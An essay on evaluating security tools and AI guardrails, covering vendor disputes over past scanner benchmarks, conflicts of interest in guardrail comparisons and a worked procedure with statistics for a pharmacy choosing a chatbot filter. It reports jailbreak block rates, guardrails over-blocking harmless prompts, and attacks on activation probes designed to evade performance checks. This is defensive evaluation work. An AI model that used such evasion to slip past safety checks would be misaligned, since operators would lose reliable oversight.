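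A reasonable compromise is to publish the policy, the labelling instructions and some examples immediately, and the whole test when a new one replaces it. Vendors could then challenge the test's answers, though only after the scores had appeared. Training on old items can help with new ones of the same kind, so the evaluator should also use different writers or sources for each new test.

Scores from successive tests are not comparable, because one test may be harder than another. The evaluator can roughly correct for this by running an unchanged guard model on both. If the model's recall falls from 80% to 70% at a similar false positive rate, the new test is probably harder, and a new product with 75% recall on the new test has done better than the old model.

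## Vendors' objections and who runs the comparison

Vendors whose scanners scored badly have often disputed the results, and some of their objections were right. One scanner's count of detected flaws rose from 56 to 95 when its maker repeated a consultant's test more carefully. Most people in these disputes, including some of those behind the tests, had something to sell, which is a good reason to check their claims but doesn't make them false. The same applies to guardrail comparisons, since three of the four examined below involve a company that sells guardrails or related products.

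### The OWASP Benchmark dispute

Contrast Security, which sells an IAST tool, announced on 23 September 2015 that the tool had scored 92% on the OWASP Benchmark. Its press release, *US Department of Homeland Security-funded project documents weak performance of application security* (2015), gives 33% for the best commercial SAST tool and 17% for the best commercial DAST tool. The Department of Homeland Security had helped to fund the Benchmark. The release quotes a department official who hopes the Benchmark will lead to better tools but does not mention Contrast.

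The release calls these figures accuracy, which makes the rivals look worse than they were, because flipping a coin is 50% accurate but scores 0. On a test with equal numbers of real flaws and decoys, a tool that scores 33 is right about 67% of the time, and one that scores 92 is right 96% of the time. OWASP is partly to blame, because it named the number the "Benchmark Accuracy Score".

The argument about IAST had started before the announcement. Jason Schmitt ran HP's Fortify division, which sold a static scanner. In *Software Security Is Hard But Not impossible* (Schmitt, 2015), he argued that IAST works only for Java and .NET programs, and only on code that runs during testing. He compared an IAST tool to a police speed trap, which catches only the drivers who pass it. He also argued that monitoring everything would slow the program down, so he expected vendors to cut corners.

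*Why It's Insane To Trust Static Analysis* (Williams, 2015) replied that static tools have coverage gaps too. Jeff Williams was Contrast's chief technology officer and had chaired OWASP for eight years. He wrote that static tools lose track of data inside large libraries and stop analyzing complicated code without any warning, whereas developers who use IAST can at least see which code they have tested. He cited the Benchmark as evidence that static tools are inaccurate.

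The Benchmark cannot settle this argument, because its ready-made script and simple test cases make coverage easy for both kinds of tool. A better test would use real applications with known flaws and limit the IAST tool to the code that the developers' ordinary tests run.

Veracode, which sold static and dynamic testing, made more specific objections. It disclosed that it also resold Contrast's technology, so it had a commercial interest on both sides.

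Veracode's main complaint was that the script gives IAST tools unrealistically high coverage. It proposed multiplying an IAST tool's score by the share of code that testers cover in practice, and used 65% as an example. The arithmetic is sound if real flaws and decoys are equally likely to go untested, since the tool flags nothing in code that nobody runs. At 65% coverage, Contrast's score would still be about 60, down from 92. Coverage would have to fall to 36% for Contrast to score the same as the best static tool.

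Veracode also complained that people were comparing scores from different versions of the Benchmark. Contrast's release may have done this. It describes a test with over 21,000 cases, but only the later, much smaller version fully supported DAST tools, so its DAST and SAST scores probably come from different versions. Veracode also wanted recall and the false positive rate reported separately, because it considers a missed flaw worse than a false alarm, up to a point.

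One objection from vendors had already succeeded. Some test cases put text from a cookie into a web page, and the Benchmark's developers had labeled them harmless because an attacker would need an existing cross-site scripting flaw to change a visitor's cookie. The makers of Fortify, Burp and Arachni disagreed. OWASP saw good arguments on both sides and removed the cases in August 2015. Fortify's maker stood to gain from the change, but its argument was reasonable.

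In October, the dispute reached OWASP's board. The agenda (OWASP, 2015) lists concerns about certain vendors' use of the Benchmark's brand, and questions to the project's leader, Dave Wichers, about conflicts of interest. OWASP's *User:Wichers* describes him as a co-founder of Aspect Security, a consultancy, and a member of OWASP's board until 2013. Contrast evidently had ties to Aspect. Contrast Security's *The Importance of Adding A7 Insufficient Attack Protection to the OWASP Top* defends both companies against the accusation that they had benefited from another OWASP project. None of this shows that Wichers favoured Contrast.

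On 9 December, the board returned the Benchmark to "incubator" status until it had several community supporters and was independent of vendors. OWASP (2016) announced the decision on 5 January. The board called the project beneficial but technically limited, and said it was uncomfortable with how the project had been used to promote a vendor's tool. It did not say that Contrast's score was wrong. Contrast was still using the Benchmark in its marketing a year later, in *Accurately Assessing AppSec with the OWASP Benchmark Project* (Contrast Security, 2016).

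OWASP had itself complained about organisers with a stake in the results. In an open letter in November 2004, it criticised the Application Security Consortium, a group of vendors that included F5 and Imperva. The group planned to write minimum criteria for web security products and rate its own products against them. OWASP said the vulnerabilities in the criteria closely matched those the vendors' type of product could detect. As an example of what such criteria could leave out, it described a security researcher who mistyped his six-digit shipping number by one and saw another customer's account. The researcher said no application firewall could have prevented this.

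OWASP offered to write open criteria and build a test application, which an independent company would use to test the products. Vendors would not see the application's code beforehand and would have to agree to free publication of the full results. OWASP's Benchmark did not meet this standard in 2015, because vendors could study the test cases and run the test themselves.

### Larry Suto's web scanner tests

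Larry Suto, a security consultant, compared three DAST tools in 2007 by giving each one a website's address and leaving it to find the pages. NTOSpider, made by NT OBJECTives, did far better than IBM's AppScan and HP's WebInspect. According to hkashfi (2007), a security blog, the HP subsidiary that made WebInspect soon published a paper disputing Suto's method. Other critics said he should have trained the scanners first by showing them which pages to test.

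Suto tried both approaches in SemiAccurate's *Web Security Scanners Evaluated* (2010). He tested seven products on the demonstration sites that scanner vendors run for customers. Training raised the share of known flaws that Hailstorm found from 40% to 62%, so the critics were right that training matters for some scanners. NTOSpider's share rose only from 92% to 94%, and it ranked first both times.

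*Comparing web application scanners* (Stuttard, 2010) lists how many flaws each scanner found. Dafydd Stuttard wrote for PortSwigger, which makes Burp. The last column of the table gives the main objection or reservation about each figure.

| Scanner | Flaws found | Objection or reservation |
|---|---|---|
| NTOSpider | 145 | Suto counted some flaws several times |
| Hailstorm | 96 | – |
| AppScan | 85 | – |
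| Acunetix | 73 | Suto did not log the scanner in |
| Burp | 56 | Suto did not scan every relevant request |
| WebInspect | 52 | Some flaws on the list are false and others are missing |
| Qualys | 44 | Qualys ran the scans itself, without training |

Stuttard spent a couple of hours repeating the test and made sure that Burp scanned every relevant request. Burp found 95 flaws, which would have moved it from fifth place to third. But he did not take the same care with the other scanners, and at least one of them may have needed it.

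Acunetix's *Latest comparison report from Larry Suto* points out that Suto's own method required him to log the scanners in. Four of the flaws Acunetix's scanner missed were on a page that only logged-in users can open, and the scanner found them when Acunetix repeated the test. The article names nine such flaws in all and mentions others. Counting those nine would raise the scanner's total to 82, just behind AppScan's.

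HP's objection is less convincing. CGISecurity's *Larry Suto Web Application Security Scanner Comparison Report Inaccurate Vendors Say* (2010) quotes HP as saying that some of the listed flaws were false positives and that WebInspect had found others that Suto left out. But according to the second half of Suto's report, in SemiAccurate (2010), WebInspect missed 42% of the flaws on its own demonstration site even after training. HP could have answered by publishing the list of flaws on that site. A commenter on the CGISecurity article, apparently Suto, complained that HP had published no real findings.

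Invicti, the company behind Netsparker, ran Suto's test on its own scanner, which Suto had not included. *Netsparker Detects More Web Vulnerabilities Than Other Scanners in Larry Suto Report* (2010) reports 103 flaws, which would put Netsparker second. It also changes Suto's formula for the staff time each scanner requires, adding three minutes to check each flaw found. This adds 435 minutes to NTOSpider's total but much less to Netsparker's, because Netsparker confirms most of its findings automatically. The change is reasonable because checking findings takes time, but Invicti chose a correction that helped its own scanner.

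The same article found a mistake in Suto's list. One page on Acunetix's demonstration site ran a visitor's command only if it exactly matched a fixed text containing Acunetix's name. Acunetix used the page to demonstrate its scanner, and an attacker could not exploit it.

Even NTOSpider's large lead is doubtful. In a few cases, only NTOSpider found a flaw in a request with many parameters, and Suto counted each parameter as a separate flaw although they all behaved identically. Stuttard says that counting each of these flaws once makes NTOSpider's total similar to those of the other leading products.

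Some people suspected that NT OBJECTives had helped to produce the result. Acunetix found a server log entry from a copy of NTOSpider that seemed to be running from a source code folder, which only NT OBJECTives employees should have had. Acunetix acknowledged that this was too little evidence for an accusation. Suto had said openly that he sometimes asked vendors for help training their scanners, so there may be an innocent explanation. Stuttard did not believe that anyone had cheated.

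### Evidence that could settle an objection

A losing vendor's objection is little evidence by itself that a test was unfair, since vendors would probably object to a fair test too. Mike Rothman, a security analyst who had worked for vendors, observes in *The Death of Product Reviews* (2010) that losers always blame the reviewer. But many objections contain testable claims, as the table shows.

| Objection | Example | Evidence that would help decide it |
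|---|---|---|
| Wrong configuration | Suto did not log Acunetix's scanner in | A new run with the vendor's documented settings, and equal care for its rivals |
| Old version | An old version of FindSecBugs scored far lower on the OWASP Benchmark than a later one | Both versions on the same test, and on new cases that the vendor has not seen |
| A task the tool was not built for | Burp is meant for hands-on testing, not unattended scans | The vendor's documentation and advertising from before the test |
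| Unrealistic cases | A script runs all of the OWASP Benchmark's code for IAST tools | Results on real applications with ordinary test coverage |
| Interested organiser | Contrast and the OWASP Benchmark | A new run by someone with no stake in the result, using published data |

Objections about configuration are easy to test, but the right configuration depends on the buyer. CGISecurity's author, who used to work for the maker of WebInspect, says that scanners need an expert to adjust them for each site. In a comment that appears to be his, Suto says he told several vendors much the same, and they worried that this would hurt their products' reputation for ease of use. A vendor that advertises a scanner as easy to use can hardly object when someone tests it with the default settings. Buyers should look at those results unless they have an expert to adjust the scanner, in which case they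 should look at the results after adjustment.

Burp shows why a new version needs new test cases. Suto's test exposed gaps in it, and after Stuttard fixed them, Burp found 16 more flaws on the same sites. The fixes may be a real improvement, but retesting on the same sites cannot show how much they help elsewhere.

An organiser's stake in the result is harder to deal with, because repeating a test checks only the scores, not the organiser's choice of test cases and competitors or its decision to publish. Suppose ten vendors sell equally good products, and each runs a fair test of all ten but publishes it only if its own product wins. On average, one of the ten tests would be published, and any published test would show its publisher winning.

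Vendors can also influence a comparison by refusing to take part. WhiteHat Security declined to join Suto's 2010 test, and Rothman thinks it was probably right, because its sales staff then had no bad result to explain. He adds that a market leader such as Cisco has little to gain from a product review. A comparison may therefore omit some of the products buyers most want to know about.

### Licences and confidential results

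OWASP warns that publishing a commercial scanner's Benchmark score may violate its licence. It has results for several commercial scanners but has published only an average for six SAST tools and an anonymous scorecard for each. Contrast could advertise its own score of 92%, but readers could not find out which product had scored 33%, so they could not ask its vendor whether it had been configured correctly.

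This should be less of a problem for guard models that anyone can download. IBM Research, for example, releases its Granite Guardian models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people test them and publish the results. Guardrails that run as cloud services are more like commercial scanners, because customers have to accept the provider's terms of use. An evaluator should read those terms before testing a service.

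NIST persuaded toolmakers to take part in SATE by limiting their risk. *Static Analysis Tool Exposition (SATE) V* says a team could withdraw before the deadline and NIST would never disclose that it had signed up. Teams could also submit runs with custom settings if they described them, and could send corrections to NIST's preliminary verdicts. The rules on settings and corrections dealt with many possible complaints before NIST published anything.

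In return, the public learned less. *Static analysis tool exposition (SATE) 2010 Call for participation* (Okun, 2010) still promised to release the tools' reports and NIST's analysis. NIST kept both confidential in the fifth SATE, so outsiders could no longer check its verdicts or calculate the overlap between tools themselves. Teams could publish their own results, but those that had done badly had little reason to.

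The right to withdraw may also have made scanners look better than they are. NIST planned to give teams the test programs in June 2013 and set a deadline in early September. It also gave them the list of CVEs, and the answers for the Juliet programs were public, so a team could estimate much of its score before deciding whether to stay. If some weak tools dropped out, the average score of the rest would be higher than the average for the whole market, and readers could not tell.

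Confidentiality did less harm to NIST's own purpose. *SATE V Report* (Delaitre, Stivalet and colleagues) describes the goal as proposing a method for assessing tools, which does not require naming them.

### Who ran the guardrail comparisons

The table shows who organised four guardrail comparisons, what stake they had in the result and who came first.

| Comparison | Organiser's stake | First place | Open to outside checks |
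|---|---|---|---|
| GuardBench | The European Commission's research centre, a public body | IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | Public leaderboard, mostly existing datasets |
| Artificial Analysis, 2026 | Partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the models tested | No overall winner declared | Public datasets, with prompts and settings disclosed |
| Palo Alto Networks, 2025 | Sells AI security products, but tested none of its own | Platforms not named | Sources of the prompts named |
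| Fiddler, 2025 | Sells one of the products tested | Fiddler | Datasets described as public but not named |

Fiddler's *Enterprise Guardrails Benchmarks Analysis* (2025) ranks the company's own product first on accuracy, speed and cost in all three of its tests. In the jailbreak test, Fiddler's product had an F1 of 0.94, compared with 0.92 for Amazon's service and 0.87 for Microsoft's.

The lead over Amazon is small, and the way Fiddler calculated the scores may have contributed to it. Fiddler gives each product's "best F1", which presumably means the F1 at whichever threshold worked best in the test. Its own product returns a continuous score, so it had many thresholds to choose from, while the two rivals offer only low, medium and high. Fiddler says its training data contains none of the test examples, but it doesn't name the datasets, so readers can't check this. They also can't judge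 whether a gap of 0.02 could be chance, because Fiddler doesn't say how many items it used.

In *Everyone Wins Their Own Benchmark*, Sarah Johnson (2026) warns readers about products that win every category, because real tools usually give up one advantage to gain another. Johnson works for the security vendor Endor Labs, which had just published a comparison of AI-based code scanners that it won. She says the company listed its test projects and reported the categories in which two leading AI models beat it. It also built the answer list partly by hand, and 43% of the flaws on it were missed by every tool. She admits the company did not publish how much the results varied between runs. Endor Labs had the same incentive as Fiddler but gave readers much more to check.

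Palo Alto Networks' *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* tests the built-in guardrails of three cloud platforms. The company used the same language model on all of them and set every filter to its strictest level. It ran 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreaks that had worked in an earlier study. The next table shows what the input filters blocked.

| Platform | Jailbreaks blocked, of 123 | Harmless prompts blocked, of 1,000 |
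|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 (53%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| 2 | 112 (91%) | 6 (0.6%) |
| 3 | 114 (92%) | 131 (13.1%) |

Palo Alto Networks promotes its own AI security products in the same article, so it benefits if buyers believe that built-in guardrails are inadequate. Platform 2's result is more credible because it hardly supports that belief. Platform 3 blocked two more jailbreaks than Platform 2 but also 125 more harmless prompts, 95 of which were about mathematics. Its provider could object that few customers use the strictest setting, and a second run at the default setting would show how much the setting matters. But Palo Alto Networks left out the platforms' names, which it says was to avoid bias, so the provider has little reason to reply and buyers cannot use the result to choose a platform.

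In Artificial Analysis's comparison, the choice of datasets matters more than the arithmetic. The firm calls its analysis independent but does not say whether NVIDIA paid for it or helped choose the datasets. Anyone can download most of the models and repeat the test with the published prompts, or try other datasets to see whether NVIDIA's models do as well. NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety model also had the highest F1 in the test by Harsh and colleagues, so a good result for NVIDIA would not be suspicious in itself.

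Google has more reason to object to the settings. Artificial Analysis replaced ShieldGemma's own four policies with a single one that also covers fraud, cyber abuse and other harms, and it acknowledges that this broadens the model's task. Someone could test whether the change hurt the score by running ShieldGemma with Google's policies and counting only the harms they cover. Artificial Analysis made no such change for the NVIDIA models, which it ran with NVIDIA's own templates.

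GuardBench had the most independent organiser of the four. IBM Research announced that its Granite Guardian models held six of the top ten places on the leaderboard, although all six are versions of one product. The best of them scored 86%, against 82% for the best model from another company. GuardBench predates all of these models, and most of its datasets are older still, so the models could have trained on its data even though the organiser was independent. IBM says the results show how well its models do on benchmarks it had not tested them on, but not testing on a benchmark does not rule out training on its data.

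The model in third place, Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, did much worse in Young's test, where it was far less accurate on the public prompts than its close relative Granite Guardian 3.3 8B. IBM could reasonably ask whether Young used the correct prompt template. Rerunning the smaller model on the same prompts with IBM's documented template would answer that question.

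## A procedure for comparing guardrails

Buyers need to know which guardrail makes the least damaging mistakes on their own messages, under their own policy, rather than which is best in general. A company can find this out with a few hundred harmful test items, a large sample of ordinary traffic and about 60 hours of labelling. In the example below, the guardrail that comes last on a public test is the best choice.

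| Step | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| 1. Write down the policy and the decision | Scoring a guardrail against somebody else's policy, or choosing the measure after seeing the results |
| 2. Have vendors declare coverage and check the settings | Penalising a product for harms it does not cover, or running it wrongly, as Suto did with Acunetix |
| 3. Combine the operator's own traffic, known incidents and matched pairs, and keep part of the set private | Unrealistic items, filters that recognise the source instead of the harm, and tuning |
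| 4. Have two people label each item and keep disputed items apart | A ranking that depends on one person's reading of the policy |
| 5. Record versions and repeat the run | Results that nobody can reproduce |
| 6. Report several thresholds, each type of harm and the errors expected in real traffic | A winner that would block too many customers or miss the worst harm |
| 7. Publish the verdict on every item and an overlap table | Claims that nobody can check, and a poor choice of second guardrail |

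### Before the run

Suppose a chain of pharmacies wants an input filter for its chatbot. It first writes down which messages the filter should block and how it will choose a product. It might decide that the filter can block at most 1% of harmless messages, and that missing a request for help with a deliberate overdose is as bad as missing 20 other harmful messages. The 1% and the 20 are judgements, and the chain should make them before it sees any results, because staff who prefer one product could otherwise pick numbers that favour it.

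*Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, from Mozilla.ai, is a good model for this step. It tested guardrails on a humanitarian use of chatbots, with scenarios and a guardrail policy that Roya Pakzad developed for that use. It ran the guardrails through any-guardrail, an open-source package that gives them all the same interface, so an evaluator does not have to write separate code for each one.

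Each vendor then states which of the pharmacy's rules its product covers. The evaluator reports both applicable recall and recall over the whole policy. For example, of the guard models Indira Saravanan and Fraser used, WildGuard covers misinformation but ShieldGemma does not, which would matter to a pharmacy worried about false medical claims.

NIST's rules for the first SATE are worth copying. Each tool's version had to predate the day its maker received the test programs, so the maker could not adapt the tool to them. NIST also encouraged toolmakers to submit a run with default settings alongside any custom ones, and nobody could edit the output by hand. A guardrail evaluator should also do a trial run on perhaps 20 public prompts and send each vendor its guardrail's verdicts, so that the vendor can point out a wrong template or threshold before the evaluator computes any scores.

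The evaluator also needs a rule for outputs that are not verdicts. Young found that two guard models sometimes answered a harmful request instead of classifying it. NVIDIA's model did this in 13.6% of its responses. The sensible rule is to score these outputs according to how the live system would handle them. If the pharmacy's software blocks a message when it gets no readable verdict, the output counts as a block.

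### Collecting and labelling the items

The pharmacy needs harmless messages to measure false alarms and harmful ones to measure misses. For false alarms, it draws 10,000 recent messages at random. Two people reading all of them, at a minute per message, would need about 330 hours in total. But only a message that some guardrail flags can be a false alarm. If the guardrails together flag 600 messages at the most sensitive settings in the comparison, two people can read those in a total of 20 hours. The evaluator should mix in about 500 unflagged messages so that the raters do not assume every message is suspicious.

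Those 10,000 messages will contain perhaps 20 harmful ones, too few to measure misses. The pharmacy therefore collects 300 harmful items separately. Some come from known incidents, such as conversations that staff reported, and employees write the rest in the style of real customers. The pharmacy pairs each harmful item with a harmless one that has similar wording. For example, "How can I get codeine without a prescription?" could be paired with "Why can't I get codeine without a prescription?" One of the Russian test sets in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* uses looser matching, by topic, across 17 categories.

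The evaluator can give vendors a tenth of the pairs as examples and keep the rest private.

Two people label each item independently, without seeing any guardrail's verdict. Items they still disagree on after a short discussion go into a separate group with its own scores. If 30 of the 300 items are disputed, two guardrails could differ by ten points of recall just because they classify those 30 differently.

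### Versions and repeat runs

A guardrail's score can change even when the guardrail and the test items stay the same. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports results from two separate test programs that scored the same 945 chatbot replies. One program recorded 15 more false alarms and one more miss than the other, which lowered precision from 69% to 57%. Only 6.5% of the replies were harmful, so the published figures imply 23 false alarms with one program and 38 with the other, out of more than 880 harmless replies. Evaluators should therefore publish their test software along with the guardrail's version, prompt template and settings.

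Updating a chatbot can also change the error rates of guardrails called activation probes, even if the probes themselves haven't changed, because they read the chatbot's internal calculations. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) measures this by dividing the actual false positive rate by its target. A value of 3 means a probe set to flag 1% of harmless messages now flags 3%. The paper also tests attacks that aim to cut recall on one type of harm by at least ten points without triggering checks on the probe's overall performance. An operator who reruns part of the test after every update should therefore check each type of harm separately.

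Young ran each prompt once, at a setting that allows some randomness. Running each prompt three times would show how often a guardrail changes its verdict on the same prompt. But it would not make the test larger, because 3,000 verdicts on 1,000 prompts are still evidence about only 1,000 prompts.

### How many items are enough

A perfect score on a small test proves little. If a guardrail misses 1% of harmful messages, the probability that it catches all 300 in a test is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. After a test with no misses in 300, an evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 1%. For n items with no errors, the limit is roughly 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. The limits are much wider for single types of harm. Several of Young's categories of new prompts had only ten items, and a guardrail that caught all ten could still miss about a quarter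 of such prompts. (The rule of three gives 30% here, but it is slightly too pessimistic for very small samples.)

If a guardrail gets a share p of n items right, the 95% margin of error is about

`1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)`

A share near 50% on Young's 145 new prompts has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. Halving that margin would take four times as many prompts, or 580.

Comparing two guardrails takes fewer items than these margins suggest, provided both see the same ones. On all of Young's prompts, Qwen3Guard was right 85.3% of the time and WildGuard 82.8%. Their margins of error overlap, yet the difference is statistically significant. Young used McNemar's test, which ignores every item that both guardrails got right or both got wrong. If b is the number of items only the first guardrail got right, and c the number only the second got right, then

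`χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)`

The p-value is the probability that two equally accurate guardrails would differ at least as much as observed. It is below 5% when χ² is above 3.84. The table shows two invented comparisons on 1,000 shared items.

| | Both right | Only the first right | Only the second right | Both wrong | χ² | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar guardrails | 830 | 40 | 20 | 110 | 6.7 | 0.01 |
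| Dissimilar guardrails | 780 | 90 | 70 | 60 | 2.5 | 0.11 |

In both comparisons, the first guardrail is right on 870 items and the second on 850. The lead of 20 is convincing when their verdicts differ on only 60 items, but could easily be chance when they differ on 160. Readers can't distinguish these cases using only the two accuracy figures, which is one more reason to publish the verdict on every item.

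*COGNIT-Guard* (2026) used the test to compare a guardrail that was right on 600 of 607 unseen items with a traditional classifier that was right on 579. The published χ² of 14.81, which includes a small correction to the formula, implies that the two differed on 27 items and that the guardrail was right on 24 of them.

Testing many pairs makes it likely that one will look significant by chance. Ten guardrails form 45 pairs, so Young required a p-value below 0.05/45, or about 0.001. The similar guardrails in the table would miss that limit, but they would pass if only three guardrails were compared, because the limit would then be 0.05/3, or about 0.017. Evaluators should also run the test separately on harmful and harmless items, because it gives equal weight to a miss and a needless block.

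NIST's AI 800-3 describes more elaborate statistical models for larger comparisons. In many cases these models measure uncertainty more precisely. NIST tried them on results from 22 language models.

### Choosing between three guardrails

The pharmacy is considering three hypothetical guardrails, X, Y and Z, which rank in that order on a public test. At its default threshold, X blocks 4% of the pharmacy's harmless messages, four times the limit.

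The evaluator therefore gives each guardrail the most sensitive threshold that stays within the limit, much as Karne did. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) used limits of 5% and 10%. In one of its comparisons, the paper's own model caught 79% of the harmful items at the lower limit and 89% at the higher one, so results for several limits are worth publishing. The pharmacy's limit is 1%. Its evaluator chooses the thresholds on half of the 10,000 messages and checks them on the other half. A product that returns only a verdict cannot be adjusted, so it remains a candidate only if it meets the limit as it is.

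| Guardrail | F1 on the public test | Overdose requests caught, of 100 | Other harmful messages caught, of 200 | Total caught, of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 71 | 115 | 186 |
| Y | 0.89 | 66 | 156 | 222 |
| Z | 0.86 | 88 | 125 | 213 |

The overlap table for the 300 harmful items contains everything needed for McNemar's test. With three pairs, χ² has to exceed about 5.7.

| Pair | Both catch | Only the first catches | Only the second catches | Neither catches | χ² |
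|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 160 | 26 | 62 | 52 | 14.7 |
| X and Z | 140 | 46 | 73 | 41 | 6.1 |
| Y and Z | 173 | 49 | 40 | 38 | 0.9 |

X, the public leader, is worse than both Y and Z. Y's small overall lead over Z could be chance, but there are real differences between the two on each type of harmful message. Z did better on the overdose requests, where it alone caught 26 and Y alone caught 4 (χ² = 16.1). Y did better on the other harmful messages, where it alone caught 45 and Z alone caught 14 (χ² = 16.3).

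To choose between Y and Z, the pharmacy has to adjust the test results to match its real traffic, because overdose requests make up a third of the harmful test items but a much smaller share of the harmful messages customers send. Suppose it receives 100,000 messages a month, of which 20 are overdose requests and 180 are harmful in other ways. The last column of the next table counts each missed overdose request as 20 misses.

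| Set-up | Overdose requests missed per month | Other harmful messages missed | Harmless messages blocked | Weighted misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 20 | 180 | 0 | 580 |
| X | 5.8 | 76.5 | about 1,000 | 193 |
| Y | 6.8 | 39.6 | about 1,000 | 176 |
| Z | 2.4 | 67.5 | about 1,000 | 116 |

The pharmacy should choose Z. Z misses more messages than Y in total but fewer overdose requests, so it is better if missing an overdose request is more than about six times as bad as another miss. The pharmacy had settled on 20 times. Compared with having no guardrail, Z prevents 464 weighted misses but causes about 1,000 needless blocks, so it is worth running if an ordinary miss is more than about twice as bad as a needless block.

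### How TREC pools results

Few buyers can afford to test every product on the market, but a neutral body could do it for all buyers. NIST tried something similar for scanners with SATE. Bill Pugh of the University of Maryland had proposed an exercise for static analysis like the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of tests of search systems, and NIST modelled SATE on TREC. According to NIST's *About TREC*, TREC began in 1992, and search systems became about twice as effective in its first six years.

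In TREC's classic task, NIST supplies a collection of documents and a list of topics. Participants run their own search systems and return a ranked list of documents for each topic. The collection is too large for anyone to read in full, so NIST merges the top results from many systems into a pool. NIST's assessors judge only the documents in the pool, and all others count as irrelevant. The pharmacy's evaluator used the same shortcut by reading mainly the messages that at least one guardrail had flagged.

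A pool omits whatever every system missed. Researchers did find relevant documents outside the early pools, but Soboroff and Awad (2026) explain in *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference* that this did little harm because the gaps affected all systems about equally. Justin Zobel tested how a system would score if it had not contributed to the pool by removing the relevant documents that only it had found and scoring it again. In the 1996 collection, those documents had raised a system's score by only 0.5% on average, and by 3.5% at most.

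Scanners would probably fail this check. In the second SATE, 43% of the significant flaws in NIST's sample were found by only one tool, so a new tool could be expected to find many real flaws that were missing from the list. We don't know how guardrails would do, but anyone with verdicts on every item could repeat Zobel's check. Until somebody does, a pool is safer for counting false alarms than for measuring recall.

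TREC's judges often disagree, but Soboroff and Awad report that comparisons between systems remain stable when the judgements change. Guardrail comparisons may be less stable. Two TREC judges work from the same topic, whereas two operators can have opposite policies, and in the test by Harsh and colleagues the F1 leader changed when the toxicity cut-off moved.

### Could somebody run one for guardrails?

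A TREC for guardrails would need several operators willing to supply traffic, a few written policies, trained judges and enough vendors to make the pool varied. It should differ from TREC in one way, by running the guardrails where the data is held instead of sending the test data to participants. Vendors who received the data could train on it for the next round.

In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that works this way, called AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). Outside organisations provide unreleased datasets, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests and publishes each named model's scores with measures of uncertainty (NIST, 2026). It started with three tests and results from a single model. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the first subjects are quantum dots, genomics and video events, with language tasks to follow. None of these concerns guardrails, but AITE is the most promising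 route at present because an operator with a well-labelled dataset could offer it to NIST.

A guardrail track at TREC itself would take longer to arrange. NIST's *Call for Participation* lists seven tracks for 2026, none of them on guardrails, and its *Call for Track Proposals for TREC 2027* closed on 27 September 2026. TREC's publication rules would suit guardrails well, though, because TREC publishes all results under the participants' names and forbids advertising based on them. Buyers would learn more than they did from the fifth SATE, and vendors could not use the results the way IBM Research used Granite Guardian's places on the GuardBench leaderboard. It is doubtful that vendors would accept these terms. Most of the 73 groups in TREC 2025 came from universities and research institutes, which have less to lose from a bad score.

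A test run by MLCommons might be a starting point. According to OECD's *AILuminate benchmark v1.0*, the test scores the responses of a whole AI system, with or without guardrails. An evaluator could test one chatbot with each guardrail in turn and attribute any improvement to the guardrail. But the prompts all relate to potential harms, so the results would reveal little about how often a guardrail blocks harmless requests. MLCommons also grades the responses with a group of safety models, which may miss the same harms as the guardrails.

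GuardBench is closer to a standing comparison of guardrails, with more than 30,000 prompts per language, but its leaderboard gives only F1 scores. Official guidance doesn't fill the gap yet. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 2026 on a draft about testing language models and acknowledged that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI evaluators, excludes safeguard testing.

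### Costs and objections

Labelling is the main expense. The pharmacy's raters must read 300 harmful items, 300 harmless counterparts, 600 flagged messages and 500 unflagged ones. At a minute each, two raters need about 57 hours in total, or roughly $2,300 at $40 an hour. Writing the items and settling disputes could double that, and some questions will need a pharmacist. A small company could manage with 100 harmful items, but at a recall of 80% the margin of error would be about 8 points, so the test would detect only large differences.

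A language model could do some of the labelling. TREC's new AutoJudge track will rank automatic judges by how closely their labels match human assessors'. Because an automatic judge could make the same mistakes as a guardrail, people should label at least every item on which the guardrails disagree and a random sample of the rest.

Privacy is a more serious objection, because customers tell a pharmacy's chatbot about their illnesses. The pharmacy can run downloadable guard models on its own computers, but a cloud service would receive every test message. The pharmacy would need a suitable contract for the test, but it would also need one if it bought the service, which would then receive its live traffic. The contract should also permit the test, because some commercial services restrict adversarial testing in their terms, and Young had to leave those out.

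An evaluator can publish results without exposing anybody by releasing a file that gives each item's number, type of harm, label and verdicts, but not its text. Readers can use that file to recalculate McNemar's test and the overlap table, though they would still have to trust the labels. NIST let vendors challenge its labels. An evaluator with a private test could do the same by showing each vendor 20 of its guardrail's apparent errors, chosen at random, and then retiring those items. If the vendor proves that five of the 20 labels are wrong, the evaluator has to recheck the rest.

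Cryptographically secure environments may make private tests easier to trust. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind pilot that runs proprietary benchmarks in such environments. A similar arrangement might let an evaluator test a vendor's guardrail without either side revealing its model or test items to the other. It would not correct wrong labels, so an independent person would still have to read a sample of the items.
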